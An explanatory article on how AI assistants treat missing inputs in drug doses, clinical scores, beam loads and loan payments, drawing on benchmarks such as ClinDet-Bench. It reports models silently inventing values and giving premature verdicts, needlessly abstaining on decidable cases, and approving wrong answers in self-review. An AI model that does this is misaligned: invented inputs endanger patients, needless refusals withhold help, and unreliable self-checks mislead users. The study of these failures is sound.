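# AI assistants and calculations with missing inputs in clinical, engineering and financial work

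## How a missing input becomes a believable wrong number

Many professional calculations need a few specific inputs to give a single result. A weight-based drug dose needs the patient's weight, a beam check needs the span and the load, and a loan payment needs the interest rate and the term. People now ask AI assistants to do these calculations and often leave out one of the numbers. The assistant can ask for the missing number or supply one itself. If it supplies one without saying so, the reply contains a silent fill and looks the same as one based on real data.

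Suppose someone asks for a six-year-old's dose of a medicine at 15 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the child's weight. The assistant assumes 20 kg, a typical weight for that age, and answers 300 mg. The child actually weighs 14 kg, so the right dose is 210 mg. The assistant's answer is 43% too high, at about 21 mg/kg.

A weight of 20 kg is plausible for a six-year-old. In the boys' growth table from Medical Algorithms, an online reference, the median at age six is 20.69 kg and the 5th percentile is 16.93 kg. A six-year-old who weighs 14 kg is lighter than the median three-year-old. That is rare, but underweight children do turn up where drugs are dosed in a hurry. *Accuracy of Paediatric Advanced Weight Prediction in the Emergency Room-eXtra Length*, a 2025 study of a tape for estimating weight, reported that 13 of its 100 participants were underweight by body mass index for age, though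 few of them may have been as light as this child.

### Three ways an assistant calculates

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next short piece of text, then train it further to follow instructions. An assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is a language model with an interface and usually some other software around it. During training, the model learns many associations between descriptions and numbers. "About 20 kg" is a likely continuation of a sentence about a six-year-old's weight, even if nobody has weighed the child.

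The assistant can do the whole calculation in text by writing out the multiplication. If it invents the patient's weight, that number appears as a phrase in the working, or not at all if the reply gives only the dose.

The assistant can also write a short program, typically in Python. In that case, it makes up the missing weight by writing a line that sets the weight to 20. The line is valid code, and the program runs normally.

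The remaining way is a tool call, a structured request to run an existing program, such as a dose calculator, with named arguments. The tool's schema lists those arguments, their types and units, and whether each is compulsory. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the application sends the model the tool's definition with the user's request, the model returns a call with the inputs filled in, and the application's code runs the function. The user never enters the arguments directly. If the schema marks weight as a compulsory number, it ensures only that the call includes some number for weight, so an invented value such as 20 would pass.

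Anthropic's developer guide, *Tool use with Claude*, describes a weather tool that requires a location. If the user asks only "What's the weather?", the model may call the tool for New York in degrees Fahrenheit. According to the guide, the Opus models are much more likely to recognise that a value is missing and ask for it, while the Sonnet models might ask or might "infer a reasonable value". Anthropic also warns that its small Haiku models may infer missing parameters. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a test of when models should call tools, treats such guesses as errors and expects the model to ask a follow-up question if the user has left out a required parameter. A guessed location hardly matters in a weather report, but a dose calculator receives its inputs through the same mechanism, so a model could guess those too.

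### Why exact arithmetic does not help

Calculator tools prevent many arithmetic errors and misremembered formulas. The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for assistants using OpenAI's GPT models. But a calculator doesn't check where its inputs came from. It returns 300 mg for a weight of 20 kg whether someone measured the weight or the model guessed it.

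In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 1,100 patient cases covering 55 clinical calculators. Both models are far weaker than the best current systems. Hand-written code for 22 of the calculators was right on all 440 of the cases it covered when given the correct inputs. When the models had to find the inputs in the patient's note first, the code was still right on about 97%. When the models could read only the first 250 words of each note, which could cut off some of the inputs, accuracy on the same 440 cases fell to about 81% for both models, although the arithmetic was as exact as before. Some of that loss may be harmless, since the system declines to answer when it cannot extract a usable set of values.

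Accuracy fell more steeply with model-written code. The larger model's programs gave the right answer in 90.5% of all 1,100 cases when the prompt included the formula and the correct values, and in 44.7% when it included neither. Because both were removed at once, the comparison does not separate the effect of wrong inputs from that of formulas the model recalled badly. The computer ran each program as written, but this did little good when the inputs or the formula were wrong.

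### Where the filled-in value comes from

Population averages are the obvious source of a substitute value, and their accuracy for children's weights has long been studied. Cattermole and Wells (2021), in *Time to stop using age-based weight estimation*, report that age formulas usually put 35% of estimates within 10% of the true weight, 65% within 20% and 80% within 30%. A weight-based dose is off by the same percentage as the weight, so about one child in five, including the 14 kg child, would receive a dose more than 30% off. Charlton, Capsey and Moat (2020), in *Is weight just a number?*, found that the age-based guidance used by UK ambulance crews put 37% of estimates within 10% and 60% within 20%, against a reference standard of 70% and 95%. Cattermole and Wells add that where obesity is common, as in the UK, age formulas are more likely to underestimate weight and lead to too small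 a dose, the opposite of the error in the opening case.

A formula with a smaller average error can still be far off for an individual child. In *Is the APLS formula used to calculate weight-for-age applicable*, a 2012 study of 1,723 children in Trinidad, researchers fitted a new age formula to their own patients. Among the five-year-olds, its average error was 0.3 kg, but the limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of individual errors, ran from 7.9 kg too low to 8.5 kg too high. *How and Why Paediatric Weight Estimation Systems Fail* (2020) identifies underweight and overweight children as among the groups for whom an estimation method can fail, and a formula that uses only age cannot distinguish them from other children of the same age.

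A model can also fill in a missing input with a textbook default, such as the 70 kg adult, the 30-year mortgage or the load in a manual's worked example. These defaults carry more authority than a guess, but they sometimes conflict. The older formula from the Advanced Paediatric Life Support course (the APLS of the Trinidad study) doubles the sum of the age and four, which gives 20 kg at age six. Luscombe and Owens's formula, three times the age plus seven, gives 25 kg. At 15 mg/kg, the dose for the same unweighed child is 300 mg or 375 mg, depending on which formula the model reproduces.

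A model can also take a value from an earlier record. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a widely used set of clinical calculation problems, describes a patient note with two results for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function: 1.0 mg/dL from an outpatient visit and 2.0 mg/dL from the emergency department. The model GLM-4.7 used the outpatient result. The Cockcroft-Gault formula divides by creatinine, so the estimate of kidney function was twice what it should have been. The correct value was in the note, but if it had been missing, the outpatient result would have been the only creatinine on file, and a reader who saw only the final estimate could not have known how old that result was.

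The wrong numbers that are hardest to notice come from treating a missing finding as normal, because no single number in the reply looks invented. The Glasgow Coma Scale, for example, grades consciousness from 3 to 15 by adding scores for eye opening, speech and movement. A note might record that a patient opens their eyes to voice (3 points) and obeys commands (6 points), but not mention speech. An assistant that assumes speech is normal adds the full 5 points and reports 14, which clinicians usually class as a mild head injury. If the patient was only making sounds, speech scores 2 and the total is 11, a moderate injury.

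### Errors that resemble a silent fill

Several other faults can also produce a wrong dose, but they have different remedies. In an arithmetic slip, the inputs are right but the calculation is wrong, as when 15 times 14 comes out as 2,100. In a unit error, the assistant reads a weight of 31 pounds (14 kg) as 31 kilograms and returns 465 mg. Ocampo Osorio's team checked a sample of the failures that remained when models were given every formula and value. They found that the models had invented unit conversions for inputs that needed none and had been off by one band in scoring tables.

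A wrong formula can be hard to spot. In one kidney-function case, the model worked from memory and put the patient's actual weight of 61.0 kg into Cockcroft-Gault, where the benchmark's rule called for an ideal weight of 52.8 kg. It got 46.81 instead of 40.96. The patient's weight was known, but the model had the wrong rule for choosing between weights. When a model misreads a value, the correct value is available but the model uses another, as GLM-4.7 did with creatinine and the Qwen models did when they used a heart rate as a respiratory rate.

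In all of these cases, an assistant that knew the correct formula could have worked out the right answer from the information it had. When an input is missing, that information is not enough, however good the assistant is at arithmetic or reading.

Graders differ in how they separate missing inputs from other errors. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) checks clinical calculations for missing variables separately from wrong formulas, wrong values and wrong arithmetic, which most benchmarks do not do. But its check compares the answer with a list of the correct values for the case, so it is designed to catch a model that overlooked an available input. The grader is also instructed to ignore whether the values are accurate, so a made-up weight of 20 kg would pass the check.

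### Why ordinary checks let it through

The usual defence against a bad number is to ask whether it looks right. That works well for slips and unit errors, because they tend to throw the result a long way off. Most readers would question a dose of 2,100 mg for a small child, and a weight of 31 kg for a six-year-old is well above the 95th percentile of 26.34 kg in the Medical Algorithms table. A silent fill is harder to catch this way because the model supplies a typical value, which gives a typical result. A dose of 300 mg, for example, is correct for an ordinary six-year-old.

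More formal checks also miss the error if they use the same invented weight. Software that divides the dose by the weight on file gets 300/20, or 15 mg/kg, and approves it. Redoing the multiplication gives 300 mg again. Asking the assistant a second time may well produce the same 20 kg, since it would draw on the same associations.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues tested two common safeguards on the 440 cases, with the models recalling the formulas and extracting the values themselves. In the first, the model generated five programs, and the researchers took an answer that at least two agreed on. This raised the larger model's score from 57.6% to 57.7% and the smaller one's from 39.7% to 43.5%. In the second, the model saw any error message from its program and tried again, which changed neither model's score by more than 0.2 percentage points. A program with a wrong number in it usually runs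 without an error message. The failures included both wrong formulas and wrong inputs, so the experiment is indirect evidence about silent fills, but it fits the reasoning.

### Five responses to a gap

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, define a missing-premise problem as one that resembles a properly specified task and lacks at least one premise needed for a unique answer. They sort a model's possible replies into five kinds, and also score them in order to train models. Under slightly plainer names, the five look like this for the opening case:

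| Response | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fill | Supplies the missing input and does not say so | "Give 300 mg." |
| Stated assumption | Supplies the missing input and says which value it used | "Assuming the child weighs 20 kg, give 300 mg." |
| Abstention | Declines to give a result because information is missing | "I can't give a dose without the child's weight." |
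| Conditional answer | Gives the result as a formula or table over the missing input | "Give 15 mg per kilogram: 210 mg at 14 kg, 300 mg at 20 kg." |
| Clarifying question | Asks the user for the missing input | "How much does the child weigh?" |

When a child's dose depends on weight, asking a parent for the weight takes little time and usually gets a good answer. Resuscitation Council UK's 2025 paediatric guideline recommends using the weight that parents report whenever it is available, even in an emergency, and ranks age formulas below methods based on the child's length. Cattermole and Wells found that parents' estimates were within 10% of the true weight in 67–80% of cases, about twice the rate for age formulas. If a parent is the one asking about the dose, an assistant that assumes 20 kg ignores the better source. Questions do take the user's time, and an assistant need not ask about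 an input that could not change the decision.

The conditional answer is useful when nobody can supply the weight yet, because a reader who learns it later can finish the calculation. Abstention is safe, but the reader learns only that something is missing.

Tong and colleagues treat the five as exclusive, but real replies often mix them. "Assuming 20 kg, give 300 mg, but what does the child weigh?" both assumes and asks, and its safety depends on whether the reader gets as far as the question. A stated assumption also protects the child only if it reaches someone who can correct it. If software copies "300 mg" into a prescription field and drops the rest of the sentence, the assumption becomes a silent fill.

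## Deciding whether a missing input matters

An assistant needs to ask about a missing input only if some plausible value of it would change what the user does next. The same five steps work for a dose, a beam or a loan:

1. Write down the formula and any threshold that the decision depends on.
2. List the required inputs with their units.
3. Mark each input as known or unknown.
4. Compute the bounds, the lowest and highest results still possible over plausible values of the unknown inputs.
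5. Compare the bounds with the threshold. If both fall on the same side, the decision is determinable and the assistant can answer without asking. If the threshold lies between them, any answer is premature.

### A dose that depends on kidney function

The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a patient with poor kidney function may need a smaller dose or a different drug. Suppose a drug's label sets the cut-off at a creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min. A doctor asks about a woman of 80 with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and leaves out her weight. The formula is Cockcroft-Gault, here with the constants from *Comparative Determination of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Formulae*:

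clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for a woman

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL. The units belong on the list because the constant depends on them. Many laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L, and for those results *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children* gives a version with 0.814 in place of 72. This woman's creatinine is 106 µmol/L, and entering 106 in the first version would give a clearance below 1 mL/min.

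Only her weight is unknown. Each kilogram adds 0.59 mL/min to the clearance, so it is 41 mL/min at 70 kg and 27 mL/min at 45 kg, and it crosses the cut-off at about 51 kg. An assistant that assumed 70 kg without saying so would put her in the higher category, which would be wrong if she weighs less than 51 kg, as many 80-year-old women do.

Now suppose her creatinine is 2.5 mg/dL. Her clearance is 13 mL/min at 45 kg and 28 mL/min at 100 kg, so it stays below 30 at any weight in between, and the assistant can name the category without asking for her weight. If the label also had a cut-off at 15 mL/min, her weight would matter again.

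An estimated input should go into the calculation as a range, not as a known value. *Renal Dose-Adjustment Concordance in Critically Ill Patients with AKI and CKD* used weights from intensive-care charts that did not consistently separate measured weights from estimated ones. For the woman in the first case, a charted weight of 55 kg gives a clearance of 32, which is safely above the cut-off if someone weighed her. If the weight was an estimate that could be off by 10%, her clearance could be anywhere from 29 to 36, and the decision is unsettled because that range includes the cut-off.

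"Weight" can also be ambiguous. Actual weight overestimates clearance in overweight patients, and *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* describes an adjusted weight for them. If the woman weighs 80 kg and is 155 cm tall, her clearance is 47 with her actual weight, 36 with the usual adjusted weight and 28 with her ideal weight, which depends on height. Her category remains uncertain until somebody says which weight the rule calls for. The Cockcroft-Gault code that Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested in *Unknown is not normal* reproduced only 51% of the answers for one sample of benchmark notes, because the benchmark switches between the three weights according to body mass index.

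The bounds account for the missing input but not for the formula's own error, so a result close to the cut-off deserves caution even when every input is known. According to *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*, Cockcroft-Gault is no longer used for routine estimates of kidney function but still appears in drug labelling, and it was derived mostly from data on men under 70. *Indexing for body surface area when assessing kidney function* advises against using it for dosing at all, partly because weight is a poor measure of muscle mass.

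### Bounds and determinability

In the general definition, L and H are the lowest and highest results the calculation can give when the known inputs are fixed and the unknown ones take any plausible combination of values. The decision depends on whether the result reaches a threshold, T.

- If L ≥ T, the result reaches the threshold whatever the missing values are.
- If H < T, it never does.
- If L < T ≤ H, the decision is open.

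L and H are both possible results, so in the third case at least one plausible set of values gives a result on each side of the cut-off. If a rule has several cut-offs, the decision can be determined only if none of them lies between L and H.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) use the same test in *ClinDet-Bench*, a benchmark for language models, taking the lowest and highest possible scores as the bounds. One of their examples is CHADS2, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. An earlier stroke or mini-stroke scores 2 points. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more score 1 each, and a total of 2 or more means high risk. A patient who has already had a stroke scores at least 2, so the risk is high even if nobody recorded the other four items. If all we know is that a patient is 80, the score could be anything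 from 1 to 6, so the risk category can't be determined.

The more inputs are missing, the more often the decision is left open. Vera Zúñiga simulated emergency patients for six clinical calculators, including Cockcroft-Gault, and left out inputs at random. When each input had a 10% chance of being omitted, the category was open in 25% of cases. The share rose to 61% at a 30% chance and 82% at 50%. At a 30% chance, about two cases in five therefore needed no question about the missing inputs.

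### Why checking the corners is enough

In the Cockcroft-Gault formula, clearance always rises with weight. If weight can be anything between 45 and 100 kg, the lowest and highest clearances are therefore at those two weights, and there is no need to try the ones in between. A formula is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others held fixed, moves the result in only one direction.

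With two unknown inputs, the plausible values fill a rectangle, and with three they fill a box. From any point inside, we can move each input in turn to whichever end of its range doesn't raise the result. We finish at a corner, where the result is no higher than at the starting point. The lowest possible result is therefore at a corner, and a similar argument shows that the highest is too.

With n unknown inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations of lowest and highest values. Only two need to be calculated if increasing any one input either always raises the result or always lowers it. Cockcroft-Gault, for example, gives the lowest clearance for the oldest, lightest patient with the highest creatinine, and the highest clearance for the youngest, heaviest patient with the lowest creatinine. If the woman's creatinine were missing as well, and could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 mg/dL, her clearance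 would be between 13 mL/min (at 45 kg and 2.5 mg/dL) and 118 mL/min (at 100 kg and 0.6 mg/dL).

The worst corner for a beam can pair a high load on one part with a low load on another, because load on one part can relieve the other. An engineer who checks only the heaviest load everywhere can miss it. *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025) works through such a case for the European structural design code, calculating the bending moment, the turning effect that bends the beam. When the same safety factor of 1.35 multiplies the load on both parts, the moment is 0.047 times the load times the length squared. Applying the factor only to the part whose load does harm raises the coefficient to 0.079, which is 68% more. The moment is still monotone in each load, so checking every corner finds the worst case.

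Checking only the two ends of an input's range fails when the result rises and then falls. Suppose a 10 kN object, about a tonne, sits at an unknown position on a 6 m beam supported at each end. The moment at the middle of the beam is zero when the object is over either support and 15 kNm when it is halfway between them. Checking only the ends would suggest that the position doesn't matter. The remedy is to split the range where the result peaks, here at the middle, and check the ends of each part.

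### When one gap depends on another

Testing unknown inputs one at a time can go wrong if the test assumes values for the others. The qSOFA score, a quick check in patients with suspected sepsis, gives one point each for fast breathing, an altered mental state and low blood pressure, and 2 points make it positive. If a note records normal blood pressure and mentions neither of the other two, the score could be 0, 1 or 2, so the result could be negative or positive. Testing each missing input with the other assumed normal would give at most 1 point and miss the possible positive result.

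If a program assumes a normal mental state when it tests whether the breathing rate matters, it will find a maximum score of 1 and drop the question about breathing rate. It will drop the question about mental state for the same reason, and report a negative score for a patient who may have both signs. Vera Zúñiga's definition avoids this error. It counts an unknown input as relevant if its value changes the category for at least one possible combination of the *other* unknowns, so both inputs are relevant here.

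Whether a missing input matters also changes as answers come in. If the breathing rate is normal, the score can no longer reach 2, so the mental state no longer affects this decision. This is a reason to ask one question at a time and recompute the bounds after each answer, as Vera Zúñiga's software does.

Documented facts can make a missing input irrelevant. In the HEART score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 mean moderate risk. A troponin test, which detects heart damage, adds 0 to 2 points. If the troponin result is missing and the other items come to 2 points, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 4, so the risk could be low or moderate and the assistant has to ask for the result. If the other items come to 0, the total is at most 2, and the patient is at low risk by this score whatever the troponin result.

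### A beam under a room of unknown use

A beam check compares the largest bending moment the loads can cause with the moment the beam can resist. For example, a 6 m beam carries a 3 m width of floor and is simply supported, meaning it rests on a support at each end and is free to rotate there. The permanent load, the floor's own weight, is 1.0 kN/m². The user hasn't said what the room is for, so the imposed load from people, furniture and goods is unknown.

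The load on each metre of beam is 3 × (1.35 × permanent load + 1.5 × imposed load), where 1.35 and 1.5 are safety factors. The moment is that load times the span squared, divided by 8. With the imposed loads in Dansk Standard's *DS/EN 1991-1-1 DK NA:2013* (2013), the Danish annex to the European load code, it comes out as follows:

| Use of the room | Imposed load (kN/m²) | Moment (kNm) |
|---|---|---|
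| Home | 1.5 | 48.6 |
| Office | 2.5 | 68.9 |
| General retail shop | 4.0 | 99.2 |
| Area for people without fixed seats | 5.0 | 119.5 |
| Industrial storage | 7.5 | 170.1 |

A beam that can resist 100 kNm passes for a home, an office or a small shop but fails for a dance floor, so the engineer needs to know how the room will be used. A beam that can resist only 40 kNm fails for every use listed, and the engineer can reject it without knowing the use.

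Those load values need checking against the code in force, and two generations of the code currently overlap. BSI's *BS EN 1991-1-1:2025* (2025) is the British edition of the new load code, but the 2002 edition still applies to UK buildings until 30 March 2028 unless the authority or the project specification requires otherwise. Malakatas, Stacy and Ricciardelli (2025) explain in *EN 1991 Eurocode 1* that the new edition puts the imposed loads for buildings in a single table and that each country can still set its own values. Formichi reports that the new generation keeps the safety factors of 1.35 and 1.5. In Denmark, Bygningsreglementet's *Nationale annekser til Eurocodes* lists a 2024 edition of the load annex, so a designer there should take the loads from that edition and treat the table above as an illustration.

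The country is therefore a required input. SteelConstruction.info's *Design codes and standards* tells designers to consult the annex of the country where the structure will be built. The UK figure for general office use is also 2.5 kN/m², but it rises to 3.0 kN/m² at or below ground level, which raises the moment from 68.9 to 79.0 kNm. The UK annex also allows an alternative calculation with a slightly smaller factor on the permanent load, which would lower the moment for a home to 47.2 kNm and the 119.5 kNm moment to 118.1 kNm. This choice therefore matters only for a beam very near its limit.

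Even when the user states the building's use, that may not be specific enough to determine the load. The Danish annex puts archive areas in office buildings in the same category as large shops, at 5.0 kN/m², so "it's an office" could mean a moment of 68.9 or 119.5 kNm. According to Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe*, movable partitions can add 0.5 to 1.2 kN/m² to the imposed load, which adds another 10 to 24 kNm on this beam.

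Some apparent gaps make no difference to the result. The new European code lets designers reduce the imposed load on large floor areas, and a careful assistant might wonder whether to apply the reduction here. Malakatas and colleagues give the reduction factor as 0.5 plus 10 divided by the area, capped at 1. This beam carries 18 m², for which the uncapped figure is 1.06, so the factor is 1 and the load is not reduced.

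How the beam is supported makes the largest difference. If it is a cantilever, fixed at one end and free at the other, the moment is the load times the span squared divided by 2 instead of 8. This quadruples every figure in the table, from 48.6 to 194.4 for a home and from 119.5 to 477.9 for the dance floor. The missing input here determines which formula applies, so the first step of the procedure is incomplete. Computing the bounds under each formula and keeping the lowest and highest results overall solves this.

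### Thresholds and exact amounts

The monthly payment on a loan is P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. For 300,000 over 25 years, n is 300. If the user leaves out the interest rate, the payment could be 1,583.51 a month at 4% a year or 1,932.90 at 6%, a difference of about 105,000 over the whole term.

Whether that gap matters depends on the question. If a borrower can spend 2,000 a month and wants to know whether the loan is affordable, the answer is the same at every rate from 4% to 6%. If the limit is 1,800, the answer changes at about 5.3%, so the assistant has to ask for the rate. A borrower who wants to know how much will leave the account each month needs a single figure, and a range of rates can't provide one. The assistant also has to know how the rate is quoted. The figure of 1,583.51 assumes a monthly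 rate of one-twelfth of 4%. If 4% is the effective annual rate, which includes compounding, the payment is about 1,572.

When a result is only compared with a threshold, a missing input can be harmless, and the bounds show when it is. If the result is used directly, as with most weight-based doses, including the six-year-old's, any missing input that changes it matters. A capped dose can be an exception. If a rule gives 15 mg/kg up to a maximum of 1,000 mg, every patient above 67 kg gets the same dose, so an adult's exact weight may not matter. An engineer or pharmacist may also accept a tolerance, in which case a missing input is harmless if the bounds are closer together than the tolerance.

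A missing input that doesn't affect the assistant's conclusion can still matter if the result is reused. The woman with a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL has a clearance below 30 mL/min at any weight up to 100 kg. But an assistant that assumed she weighed 70 kg might also store her clearance as 20 mL/min. If another program later compares that number with a cut-off of 15, it will rely on the guessed weight as if it had been measured. When the known inputs determine only the category, the assistant should report the category without the number.

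### What counts as plausible

All of these verdicts depend on where the ranges stop. With a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL, the woman's clearance reaches 30 at about 106 kg, so her category could be determined only because the range stopped at 100 kg. Vera Zúñiga's simulated patients weighed between 35 and 180 kg. Over that range, her clearance could be anywhere from 10 to 51, so her category again depends on her weight. The simulated weights follow a bell curve around 75 kg with a standard deviation of 17 kg, which puts about 3.5% of patients above 106 kg. The share is probably lower, though not zero, among women of 80.

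Watanabe and colleagues hold that a sound judgement about whether a missing input matters has to survive unlikely values as well as likely ones. This is easy to test for a points score, because each item can add only a few points and all the possible values are known. Body weight has no such natural limit, so somebody has to choose a range, and that choice trades needless questions against wrong answers. Narrowing the range to a single value is the same as silently filling in the input. If the range is wide enough to include everyone, nearly every input looks decisive, and users may start to skip the questions.

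Some ranges are better supported than others. The floor loads come from a published table that a designer must use anyway. Interest rates change, so a range that a model learned from older text may exclude today's rate. Even authoritative-looking growth tables for children can mislead. An assistant that used the 5th and 95th percentiles in the Medical Algorithms table as limits would calculate a dose of 254 to 395 mg for the six-year-old, whose correct dose is 210 mg. Those limits exclude one child in ten, and a typical value does the most harm to those children.

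Treating the unknowns as independent is a smaller worry. A corner may combine values that never occur together in one patient. Vera Zúñiga's simulation, for example, produced a few people under 40 with an improbable number of heart risk factors. An impossible corner can only widen the bounds, so the assistant may ask an unnecessary question but won't skip a necessary one. Misreading a known input is more serious, because the bounds then surround the wrong number. When Vera Zúñiga's system read real case reports, errors in reading the notes put the true category outside the bounds for 5 to 7% of them.

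An assistant can depend less on the range by running the calculation backwards to find the value at which the decision changes. For the woman with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, that value is 51 kg, and a nurse without a scale may still be able to tell that she weighs well above that. For the woman with a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL, the assistant can reply, "It is below 30 mL/min unless she weighs more than about 106 kg." This conditional answer lets someone who can see the patient judge whether such a weight is plausible. The method works best when only one input is missing. If weight and creatinine are both missing, the decision changes wherever the weight in kilograms is about 42 times the creatinine in mg/dL. Few people could judge that at the bedside, so the assistant would do better to ask for one of the two values first.

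## Judging an assistant on doses and clinical scores

Recent models rarely get a clinical score wrong when the case contains every required input. In ClinDet-Bench, a test that Watanabe and colleagues released in February 2026, eight models got 221 of 226 answers right on complete cases, but only 100 of 226 on cases where missing findings could change the decision. The other 126 answers were premature, meaning they gave a definite verdict that the case did not support.

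### Clinical scores with findings removed

The benchmark covers 16 scoring systems with a clear cut-off, including CHADS2, qSOFA and the Apgar score for newborns. A physician with ten years' experience wrote its 94 short cases. Of these, 32 are complete, 30 are incomplete but determinable, and 32 are undeterminable, meaning that the missing findings could change the decision. For each case, the model had to classify a criterion, such as high stroke risk, as "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine".

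The researchers first asked each model to explain the scoring systems, then tested it only on those it explained correctly, an average of 88% of them. Wrong answers on incomplete cases are therefore unlikely to be due to ignorance of the rules.

Of the three prompts, the plain one asked only for the verdict, and the second told the model to think step by step. The cautious prompt added a warning that mistakes would send the user to prison, and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if it was unsure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with all the models pooled in the last row.

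| Model | Complete, plain | Determinable, plain | Determinable, cautious | Undeterminable, plain | Undeterminable, step by step | Undeterminable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 100 | 97 | 97 | 34 | 38 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 82 | 86 | 57 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 50 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 60 | 77 |
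| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 81 | 62 | 64 | 73 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 89 | 89 | 32 | 36 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 73 | 69 |
| All eight | 98 | 89 | 86 | 44 | 55 | 64 |

The figures describe eight models available in late 2025, the newest being GPT-5.2 from December, and newer models have since overtaken them all. The samples are also small. No model answered more than 32 cases of one kind, so a single answer changes a percentage by three to five points. The drop from complete to undeterminable cases is much larger than that, and it was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt.

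A model could know the rules well and still get undeterminable cases wrong. o3-pro explained all 16 systems correctly and made no mistakes on complete cases, but with the plain prompt it got only 11 of 32 undeterminable cases right. GPT-5.2 got 3 of 28. Thinking step by step helped GPT-5.2 greatly but raised the other models' scores by only 3 to 11 points.

### Premature answers and needless abstention

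The benchmark includes determinable cases because a model could otherwise score perfectly by always choosing "Unable to determine". Across the 24 combinations, a higher score on one kind of incomplete case tended to go with a lower score on the other (rank correlation −0.45). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that a warning changes how often a model abstains but doesn't make it better at identifying the cases that call for abstention. In the clearest example, the cautious prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on undeterminable cases from 64% to 86% and lowered its score on determinable ones from 81% to 62%.

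Their results don't support their further claim that reducing premature answers "inevitably increases unnecessary abstention". With the cautious prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's score on undeterminable cases rose from 43% to 67% without it getting any more determinable cases wrong. Across all eight models, the prompt cut premature answers from 126 to 82, while errors on determinable cases rose from 24 to 29. If a premature answer does more harm than a needless refusal, those few lines of text are worth adding. But even with them, the models gave a definite verdict in more than a third of the undeterminable cases.

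These rates are hard to apply to ordinary use because the test was multiple-choice. The options included "Unable to determine", a cue that information may be missing. A doctor who types a question into a chat window gives no such cue, so premature answers could be more common there. On the other hand, a free reply can include a clarifying question or a conditional answer, which the test did not allow. The researchers also did not measure how doctors do on the same cases. They took human performance to be 100% in theory because the task is deterministic, but that assumption is weak evidence of how doctors perform in practice, especially when tired at the end of a shift.

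### Where the wrong verdicts came from

The physician classified all 125 errors that the models made with the step-by-step prompt, the only prompt that reliably produced visible reasoning. In 102, the model had assumed plausible values for the missing findings and based its verdict on them. In 18, it had based its response on the fact that findings were missing, and either refused to answer or chose the more severe verdict as a precaution. The other five errors fitted neither description.

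Gemini 3 Pro's answer about a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis belongs to the first group. The Glasgow-Imrie score gives one point for each of eight findings, and three or more points mean severe disease. The case supplied four findings, none of which scored a point. It left out calcium, urea, albumin and the enzyme LDH, so the score could be anything from 0 to 4. The model listed the four missing tests and calculated that three of them would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe. It then reasoned that the known results were reassuring and answered "Not met".

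It had found the bounds but disregarded them because the upper end seemed unlikely. It may have been right about that, but those four blood tests make up half of the score, and a doctor who relies on the verdict may see less reason to order them. Someone who reads the whole reply can at least spot the assumption. With the plain prompt, though, 56 of the 155 errors came with no reasoning, so the reader would have seen only a verdict.

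GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn's Apgar score. The recorded findings already added up to 7, and 7 or more counts as normal. Only muscle tone was missing, and it could not lower the total. The model noted the missing component and chose "Unable to determine" without adding up the others.

Both mistakes come from not calculating the bounds or disregarding them. A program can compute the bounds from the list of known findings, however cautious the model is.

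### Asking a model to check its own answer

An obvious safeguard is to have the model review its own work. In a separate session, Watanabe and colleagues showed each model the case and its earlier answer and asked whether the answer was correct. If the review worked, the approved answers would be more accurate than the full set of answers.

On undeterminable cases, they were less accurate with every prompt:

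| Prompt | Correct before review | Correct among approved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 of 226 (44%) | 75 of 178 (42%) |
| Step by step | 124 of 226 (55%) | 91 of 184 (49%) |
| Cautious | 144 of 226 (64%) | 86 of 158 (54%) |

When the models reviewed their own answers, they often rejected correct ones. With the step-by-step prompt, they rejected 42 answers, 33 of which were correct refusals to decide. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected ten, all of them correct. With the plain prompt, o3-pro approved all 32 of its answers, although 21 were wrong. A user who asks "Are you sure?" about a score with a missing input therefore learns little from a yes, and may talk the assistant out of a correct refusal.

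*From Scores to Steps* reports a related effect in an older and much smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, which often went ahead with a calculation without one of its required inputs. With simple step-by-step prompting, it made 308 such errors in 940 cases. When it criticised and revised its own answers for up to five rounds, the count rose to 716, even though arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 101. The model had mostly overlooked inputs that were available, but the result suggests that self-criticism can reduce arithmetic errors while causing more inputs to be left out.

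### How MedCalc-Bench counts an unmentioned finding

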